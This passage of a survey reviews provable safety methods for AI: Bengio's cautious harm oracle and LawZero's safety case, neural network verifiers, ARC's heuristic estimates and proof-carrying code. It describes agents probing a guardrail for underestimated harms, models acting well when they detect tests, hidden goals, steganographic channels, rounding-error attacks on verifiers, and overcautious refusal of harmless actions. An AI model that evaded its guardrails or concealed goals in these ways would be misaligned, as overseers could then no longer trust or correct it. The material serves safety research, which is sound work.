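The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. In the coin example, suppose the coin is fair, so W starts at 2. A head raises it to 2.8 and a tail lowers it to 1.2, for an average of 2. In general, let p be the true hypothesis's posterior, t(z) the probability it assigns to the next observation z, and m(z) the average probability that all the hypotheses assign to z, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule changes p to p × t(z)/m(z), so W becomes m(z)/(p × t(z)). Since z occurs with probability t(z), the expected new W is the sum of m(z)/p over the possible observations, which is at most 1/p, the old W. W therefore doesn't grow on average, so, like the gambler's balance in Wu and colleagues' certificate, its chance of ever reaching 1/δ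 times its starting value is at most δ.

For dependent data, the oracle therefore ranks the hypotheses from highest to lowest posterior. It keeps each hypothesis whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis always stays in this set. When it does, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set.

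### What the threshold does

Suppose the oracle has three hypotheses and is judging one action:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.0009 + 0.016 + 0.018, or about 0.035. With α = 0.05, the oracle uses A and B, and its estimate is 0.2. With α = 0.01, it also uses C, and the estimate rises to 0.9. The rule for independent data also selects C, because 0.018 is the largest product. If the limit on the probability of harm is 5 per cent, the action is allowed under the average but not under any of the cautious rules.

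Suppose the AI can choose among 100 actions. Hypothesis A gives every action a 0.001 probability of harm. Hypothesis B raises that probability to 0.2 for ten of the actions, and hypothesis C raises it to 0.9 for sixty others. B and C each agree with A about all the remaining actions. The true hypothesis, whichever it is, had a prior of 0.1.

| α | Hypotheses consulted | Actions refused | Actions with 90% risk allowed if C is true | Guaranteed confidence in the bound |
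|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0 | 60 | None |
| 0.05 | A, B | 10 | 60 | 50% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C | 70 | 0 | 90% |

If A is true, every refusal is unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems because they have no bound on how often the oracle refuses harmless actions.

The guaranteed confidence is a worst-case figure that holds whichever hypothesis is true, which is why it seems low even though C's posterior is only 2 per cent. If the priors are well calibrated, the plain average of 0.035 is the right estimate, and the extra caution only helps when the oracle's prior for the true hypothesis was too low.

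### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine had a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward was the number of places where both lists had a one, and each pull added random noise with a variance of 1. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

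A guardrail with access to the hidden list prevented nearly all deaths when the limit on harm was strict. With a limit of 10 per cent, deaths were common, as one would expect, because 25 pulls with a 10 per cent risk each are fatal 93 per cent of the time. A guardrail that used the average harm probability also prevented deaths under strict limits but not under loose ones. The cautious guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near 0 and almost nothing when α was near 1. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse.

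The experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from caution, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Each of the 1,024 possible lists had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee would require α below about 0.00005.

In a second test, the agent pulled arms at random and the experimenters checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. When α was large, this happened far more often than the theorem requires. For pulls with a true risk of 50 per cent, however, a large α usually made the estimate too low. The overall result was good because of the less dangerous pulls, where a guardrail is least needed.

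### A pessimist with a mentor

The earlier paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized reward-seeking agent that applies similar caution without a definition of harm. The agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With the posteriors above, β = 0.95 would include A and B, and β = 0.99 would include all three.

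Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who may be a person. Before each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. The agent lets the mentor choose if, under these models, the mentor would be expected to get more reward than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

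Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and consider a world model that matches the truth until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. While E hasn't happened, no data can distinguish this model from the truth, so it keeps a fixed share c of the truth's weight. The truth rarely loses most of its weight, so if β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes this model into account. Causing E would then have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

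1 − (1 − β)/(c × prior of the truth).

Here, an untestable hypothesis about a new event keeps the agent from causing such an event, whereas in the work on imitation by Cohen, Bengio and others, it gave an agent a way to misbehave.

The designers don't have to know what E is, but a program must be able to recognize it within set limits on time and memory. They may need an extremely high β. If the prior of the truth and the share c are both one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 99.999999 per cent. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so its bound covers a first cure as well as a first catastrophe. It doesn't protect against repeating something that has already happened, and it doesn't restrict the mentor. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only with very simple classes of world models.

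### Scientist AI and LawZero

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a larger system, "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals, and could act as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it (Booth 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero has since published a non-technical overview of the design and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. The models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could detect and locate the disturbances, often perfectly. One kind of disturbance imitated a common training technique, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect when it is being trained.

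LawZero's most detailed argument is a July 2026 safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It describes a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of any statement, given a context. Its training would differ from a language model's in two ways. First, an automated process would label each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as something a particular source said. For example, the network would learn that the Flat Earth Society made a claim, and would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Second, training would never reward the network for the effects of its answers on the world, a property called consequence invariance. Bengio told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that making an AI honest only requires changing the training objective and how developers process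 the data.

The guardrail in this design estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of harm, compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. It uses the network's estimate of the posterior average, which would be 0.035 in the example above, and not the worst case among plausible hypotheses. Designers can compensate with a stricter limit. But the safety case also uses the posterior to define which networks are dangerous, so unlike the 2024 theorem, its main result doesn't bound the true probability of harm. It bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous network:

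chance of a dangerous network ≤ C × R.

A network counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Some share of the randomly initialized networks at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

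The inequality follows almost immediately from these definitions. The hard part is showing that C × R is small, which Bengio and colleagues argue informally. They consider harms that would require many coordinated false answers, and expect such coordination to be very rare among networks with any given error. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favors such coordination.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety case, says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under stated conditions, but that this is not an absolute guarantee. Bengio had told Fortune in January 2026 that he was "very confident" people can build AI without hidden goals. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the network, or interactions among several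 such networks.

### Whether the truth is among the hypotheses

All these results need a true hypothesis with a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues give an example without one. A coin is fair, but the oracle gives weight only to two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time or that it lands tails 90 per cent of the time (the paper allows any such pair). Whenever heads lead by three, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and they favour the second as strongly whenever tails lead by three. The oracle will become nearly certain of each false hypothesis infinitely often.

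The usual reply is to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. This makes the premise more believable, because as far as anyone knows, programs can express every scientific theory. But if shorter programs get more weight, a world model that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α must be smaller than that. The oracle would then have to consider a vast number of strange hypotheses and would probably refuse nearly everything, which makes the bound less useful.

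Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This would greatly raise the weight of the true hypothesis, though it wouldn't separate it from hypotheses that differ only about events that haven't happened. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, could replace complete models of the world, but they list this as an open problem.

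### A neural network in place of the posterior

Nobody can calculate the posterior over such a large set of hypotheses, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The 2024 paper suggests training one to do this, but notes that finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. It also warns that an agent might learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

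Bengio and colleagues reply in the safety case that approximation errors don't give the network a motive to cause harm, and that it can decline to answer when uncertain. This is a fair answer to the worry about hidden goals, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The safety case assumes that the network's answers converge to the posterior on the queries it typically receives, and most of its conclusions about accuracy follow from that assumption. Even then, the network may be overconfident on rare queries, and an agent trying to get past a guardrail has a reason to look for them. The safety case also lists what the labelling process must do but gives no algorithm for it.

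### Defining harm

The 2024 bounds need data that carry information about harm, though not a written definition of it. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. The data may also be misleading. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a camera records it. While the camera works, both fit the data equally well. If somebody covers the camera, the next observations favour the wrong hypothesis. With a small enough α, both hypotheses are still in the plausible set before the camera first fails, so the oracle can refuse an action that would cover the camera, provided that covering it counts as harm under the correct hypothesis.

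The designers choose which event counts as harm in the safety case. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and nobody trains the network to get around it. This argument is weaker when the guardrail supervises another AI, one of the uses LawZero recommends, because that AI may well search for harms the definition leaves out.

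### A predictor without goals

Critics also worry that a network trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. In the safety case, the network trains on a fixed set of data, so nothing it causes can improve its score. Developers also must not choose between versions based on how well each performed after release.

One of its examples shows the limits of consequence invariance. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast influences the direction. Up and down are otherwise symmetrical. If the network's forecasts respect this symmetry, they can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. They can still push it towards zero, which is its own mirror image. This protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.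 Their requirement applies to the training process, so a trained network may still break the symmetry.

Another objection is that a network's answers may not reveal everything it has learned. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a confident answer from a predictor trained on labelled facts and claims would be trustworthy, even if the predictor's answers sometimes leave out what it has learned. According to the safety case, this doesn't fully solve the problem, since the weights might contain a process with its own goal that gives coherent explanations and false estimates of harm. The safety case again relies on the claims that such networks are rare and that training doesn't favour them.

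Nobody can check that answer by sampling random networks alone, because practically none would have the low error of a trained network, and the sample couldn't show what share of low-error networks are dangerous. The argument from coordination gives a reason to expect a small share, but a single goal inside a network could produce many coordinated answers without training having to find each one separately. Bengio and colleagues say their counting argument covers this case because it concerns the pattern of answers, whatever its cause. That is enough only if training doesn't favour the simple internal structures that could produce such a pattern. Their assumption that C is small includes this condition.

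## What has been proved about trained neural networks

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe would rely on a neural network's estimates of harm, and nobody has proved that such estimates are accurate. People have proved simpler things about smaller networks. A trained network is a fixed formula with known numbers, so a program called a verifier can try to show that the network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range.

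### Collision advice for aircraft

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table that gave advice for each combination of sensor readings, but it took up over 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks it uses. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters,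 but tests can't rule out a bad answer between the tested inputs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each property requires the scores to satisfy certain linear inequalities for every input in some region. Two of them require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Some properties applied to most of the networks and others to only one, making 171 combinations of property and network. The program proved 130 of them, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. Checking the two properties about an aircraft directly ahead took about eight minutes per network on average, while another property took 50 hours for a single network.

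Of the 36 violations, 35 were of one property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that these violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault in those cases was in the specification. The remaining violation was a real fault, an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

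The ten properties do not include a guarantee that aircraft won't collide. Proving this would require a model of how aircraft move when they follow the advice, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

### Ranges and cases

The ACAS Xu networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit calculates a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z), so a negative sum becomes 0. A tiny network of this kind has two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and the output

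max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest verifier calculates the range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the layer before. Both x − y and y − x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the specification, although the true maximum is 1. The calculation includes the case where both units output 1 at once, which can't happen because they depend on the same x and y.

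The range method is sound, because the true output always lies within the calculated range, but it is not complete, because it can fail to prove a bound that is true. Splitting the inputs into cases fixes this. If x is at least y, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x − y, which is at most 1. If y is at least x, the same argument applies with the units swapped. The two cases cover all inputs, so the output never exceeds 1.

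Once a verifier has fixed whether each unit is on or off, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum over a region bounded by linear inequalities. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough splits. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Using this bound for both units gives

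(x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the result without any splitting, because x and y cancel. The best current verifiers push linear bounds of this sort through the network and split only where the bounds are too loose. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the property. It lets some units temporarily break the rule max(0, z), repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five repairs. On the ACAS Xu networks, the nested splits typically went 20 to 70 levels deep, far fewer than 300.

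Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete, so no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has many clauses of the form "a or b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then

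1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A network can calculate this for each of n clauses and add up the results. The sum can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would also be a fast puzzle solver. (A few extra units take care of inputs between 0 and 1.) This obstacle is milder than Rice's theorem, since a program can always settle the question eventually.

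### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on a main track of 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 properties in all. The previous year's main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

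ACAS Xu is no longer difficult. The competition uses 186 combinations of property and network. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47, and three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. Much of this success comes from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139.

The winner of the competition was α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at the University of Illinois. Its results on some of the other benchmarks were as follows:

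| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifies small images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognizes traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

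Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Most of the image properties are robustness properties, which require that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes its classification. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers, but attention is harder to bound than ReLUs, and their benchmark excludes images that a simpler method could already verify.

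Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them less accurate. One of the competition's networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, classifies 57.2 per cent of test images correctly. For 35.5 per cent of test images, a verifier could prove that the network also correctly classifies every version in which each colour value changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

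The quadrotor benchmark comes closest to a claim about the physical world, because the verified formula includes the aircraft's motion as well as its controller. Another small network models that motion. It was trained to approximate the equations of a quadrotor in two dimensions, so the proof applies to a real quadrotor only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

Wrong answers varied a great deal between tools:

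| Tool | Share of the 3,373 properties settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 78.2% | 94 |
| Bright | 60.7% | 0 |
| NNV | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 52.7% | 1 |
| n2v | 49.7% | 0 |
| ACT | 46.2% | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 46.0% | 14 |
| nnenum | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 7.5% | 955 |

Several tools didn't attempt every benchmark, which lowers their share. The count of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, and an error of that kind can't make an unsafe network look safe. A false claim that a property holds is much more serious, but the competition's totals don't separate the two kinds of error.

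The organizers also can't detect every false claim, because they usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, for example, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. Those proofs may be valid, but the designers of the benchmark removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

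Two benchmarks are designed to catch such errors. One encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, much as the hardness proof does, and SuperSimple gave all 14 of its wrong answers on these puzzles. The other contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. The winner gave its only wrong answer on this second benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its wrong answers there.

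Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users who rely on it have to trust a large program written by an AI, just as they would have to trust one written by human programmers. Most verifiers in the competition report only a verdict. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring a proof whenever a tool claims that a property holds, so that users would need to trust only a proof checker.

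### Verified networks that fail because of rounding

The calculations above treat x and y as exact numbers, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The answer should be 1, but in single precision, a common format for neural networks, it is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The result therefore depends on the order of the steps, and different chips and software libraries add the same terms in different orders.

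Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to defeat a verifier called MIPVerify, which is complete in theory. They worked with classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, and proceeded as follows:

1. Dim an image until the verifier only just still claims that no permitted change to the pixels alters the classification.
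2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that comes closest to altering it.
3. Add random changes of at most two ten-millionths to the pixels, staying within the permitted range, until rounding errors tip the classification over.

"Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error" presents images that disprove a verifier's claim for each of five ways the software library PyTorch carries out the main calculation. It also presents a network whose weights make another verifier, CROWN, give wrong results because of rounding errors in CROWN's own calculations. Someone could submit such a network to a gate that admits only verified networks.

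The images in the first attack lay extremely close to the boundary between two classifications, so a verifier that required a reasonable margin would have rejected them. But a margin is a guarantee only if somebody has proved that rounding errors stay below it, and an adversary who chooses the weights can make those errors large. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers model the computer's arithmetic exactly or allow for its worst errors. Networks that calculate with whole numbers of limited size avoid the problem.

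Reluplex has this weakness too. Exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower, so it uses rounded numbers and periodically checks that the accumulated error is small. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness. Their 130 proofs are probably right, but they haven't been machine-checked step by step.

Rounding also makes it hard to say what counts as a violation. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would be correct under the rules. In 2026 the organizers required inputs to satisfy the limits exactly and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but the organizers no longer used it to judge another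 tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the software used for these checks also rounds.

### Why "no harmful output" is different

A verifier needs inequalities that describe both the range of inputs and the condition on the outputs. The claim "this language model never produces harmful text" provides neither. The inputs are sequences of words, and sentences with similar meanings don't fill a numerical range with fixed upper and lower limits. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what it means and who uses it. For example, a description of how a lock fails may help a locksmith or a burglar. Language models are also harder to verify because they are far larger than the transformers in the competition and produce text one piece at a time, adding each piece to the next input.

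The two sentence classifiers in the competition show how far verification has progressed with language. One learned to recognize people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other to recognize medical questions. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into points with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box that contains those points. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, and it held in 418 of 1,080 cases. The proof doesn't cover the conversion from words to coordinates, and a new paraphrase may land outside the box. A violation may be harmless, since it can occur at a point that no sentence produces.

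Without a definition of harm, developers could train a second network to score text for harm, and then try to prove that the score always stays low. The competition has a benchmark of this form for images. One network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the request. A proof would show that the two networks agree, but the picture might still contain a car at another distance, or no car at all. Similarly, any harmful text that the second network mistakenly scored low would count as safe.

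### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Some researchers have proved a weaker kind of statement about transformers, a minimum level of average accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained single-layer transformers to pick the largest of K numbers. These models had only attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each item in the input contributes to the answer.

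The most direct way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives an exact figure but quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. If each entry can be any of 64 numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and about 10³⁶ lists of twenty.

Someone who understands how the model works can do better. Suppose the model attends mostly to the largest number and outputs whatever it attends to. A proof can then check how strongly each number outweighs each smaller one, which takes at most 64 × 64, or 4,096, comparisons, and check separately that the model copies numbers correctly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a verifier that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound is still valid if the explanation is poor, but it will be weak.

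Gross and colleagues found that more understanding made the proofs shorter, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But a short proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Real networks deviate from any simple explanation in many small ways, with no pattern that a proof could use. If there are 100 deviations, each adding or subtracting 0.01, a proof must allow for a total error of 1, although the total would typically be about 0.1 if they were independent. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs.

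This is encouraging as a way of grading explanations, but it is far from a proof of safety. The models performed a toy task and lacked components that language models have, and a model could meet a bound on average accuracy and still fail disastrously in rare cases. Gross and colleagues suggest that later work might estimate the typical total of the deviations instead of bounding the worst case.

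### Estimates that may be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked for years on estimates of that kind, which it pursues through what it calls heuristic arguments. Like a proof, a heuristic argument works through a network's calculation, but it may use plausible assumptions where a proof would need a bound. For example, it may treat two quantities as independent, or an unknown distribution as a bell curve, until someone points out a reason not to.

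The small network from before shows how this works. Suppose x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we want the average output. The difference x − y has mean 0 and variance 1/6. If we treat it as a bell curve, each unit outputs 0.163 on average, so the estimate for the network is 0.326. The true average is 1/3. If someone then points out that x − y follows a triangular distribution, this advice makes the estimate exactly 1/3.

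Rare events are harder to estimate. The bell curve gives a 1.4 per cent chance that the output exceeds 1, although the proof by cases showed that this is impossible. With other distributions, the estimate could be too low, making a real danger look negligible. New information can raise or lower a heuristic estimate, but it doesn't affect the validity of a proof.

ARC also wants to avoid assuming, as ordinary testing does, that untested cases resemble tested ones. In a recent overview, one of its researchers gives the example of estimating how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we test 1,000 at random and 520 do. A statistician would estimate 52 per cent. ARC's kind of estimator starts by presuming that each number is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 1,000 results therefore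 provide information only about those 1,000 numbers, and the estimate is 50.000002 per cent. Mathematicians have proved the even split but not the independence. If the independence turned out to be false, ARC would expect to find a reason, which someone could then add to the estimator.

A language model might behave well whenever it recognizes a test, so an estimate that doesn't extrapolate from tests would be valuable. ARC hopes to observe a model's training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and use these records to estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe, even if it has never done so in a test. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. ARC wants to observe the training because it might be impossible to learn how a network works from its finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that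 nobody can learn how it works from its code.

Training against an estimate is risky, because it rewards a model for exploiting the estimator's mistakes as much as for becoming safer. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training, but it hasn't built one.

So far its results mostly concern networks with random weights. Its researchers now organize much of their work around the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture that for every network architecture and every level of precision, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. They have an algorithm that does this for plain layered networks, the same general type as those in ACAS Xu. The algorithm calculates the mean, variance and finer features of each layer's values from those of the layer before, and it reaches a given precision with less computation than sampling.

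Trained weights, unlike random ones, have structure that matters for safety. According to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it in an estimate. ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs or on defining the good behaviour that the estimate should measure. The researcher who wrote the overview calls defining good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda. The lack of such a definition is also why the verifiers can't prove "no harmful output".

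In *returning to arc* (2026), ARC's returning executive director described the programme as two bets. The first, which the director thinks very likely to be true, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, which the director gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it. At present nobody can predict from the weights of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a simple class of mathematics problems, although anyone can measure this by running the model. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

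## Proof-carrying code and hardware around an AI that is not itself verified

Nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network, but people can demand proofs about what it produces. An AI that writes a program could also write a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small checker could verify the proof without knowing anything about the network. George Necula proposed attaching proofs to programs in this way in a 1998 thesis and named the method proof-carrying code. Early versions established modest properties such as type safety, which means roughly that a program never treats one kind of data as another.

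*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling AGI by having powerful hardware run only code that carries a proof that it meets a specification suited to the risk. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. People keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

### One request, from specification to execution

Suppose a company wants a program that compresses files. The request would go through four steps:

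1. People write the specification. For compression it can be one line: for every file d up to some size, decompress(compress(d)) = d.
2. An AI writes both programs and a proof that they satisfy the formula.
3. A checker confirms that the proof is valid and that its last line is the formula people asked for.
4. If the checker accepts, the hardware runs exactly the code that the proof describes. Otherwise it refuses.

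June 2026 slides from the project behind Lean, a widely used proof checker, include a theorem of this form about programs for the common zlib format (Lean, 2026).

The AI's motives don't matter in the third step. If it wrote a compressor that loses a byte whenever a file contains the word "audit", the formula would be false and would have no valid proof. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, that has 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. A good intermediate result makes the search much shorter by splitting it into smaller ones. Searching through 40 yes-or-no choices at once covers about a trillion candidates, while two searches through 20 choices each cover about two million in total.

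The gate enforces only what the formula covers. A "compressor" that returns every file unchanged satisfies the formula. A program could also satisfy it while leaking a secret, because zlib allows many encodings of the same file and the program's choice among them can carry a message. A designer could close this channel by fixing one encoding for each file, but only if they anticipate the channel.

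Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from programs to physical devices. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before the device performs it, and a "meta-contract" governs how people may change such contracts, for example by a vote. In their main example, terrorists want an AGI to design a virus and drones to spread it. Chips would not run uncertified AI programs, DNA synthesizers would reject orders that lack a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. The hardware would erase its cryptographic keys on detecting tampering, although Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker might trigger this to disable a device. A specification for the DNA synthesizer would have to describe which molecules harm people, which requires a model of biology as well as of a program.

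They also expect that the AI itself will eventually consist of proof-carrying code. Neural networks would do the learning, other AI systems would extract what the networks had learned, and ordinary verified software would then replace the networks with no loss of performance. This seems the least supported part of the plan. Gross and colleagues had trouble with the irregularities of a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of a few numbers, and a language model is far more complicated. The gate doesn't depend on this part, since an unverified network can still submit programs and proofs. But the gate doesn't protect against harm the network does in other ways, such as by talking to people.

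### Does every safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, and argue for this from Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. They add that even the largest computers have finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

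The lack of a safety proof doesn't show that the actual system is unsafe. Suppose the only axiom about a lock is that it opens when someone inserts the right key, and the safety property is that it never opens without the right key. The axiom doesn't prove the property, because it is also true of a lock that can be opened with a hairpin. By the completeness theorem, whenever the axioms don't prove a property, some model satisfies the axioms and violates the property. But the actual lock may still be secure, because the missing proof shows only that the description allows a violation. A better description may make a proof possible.

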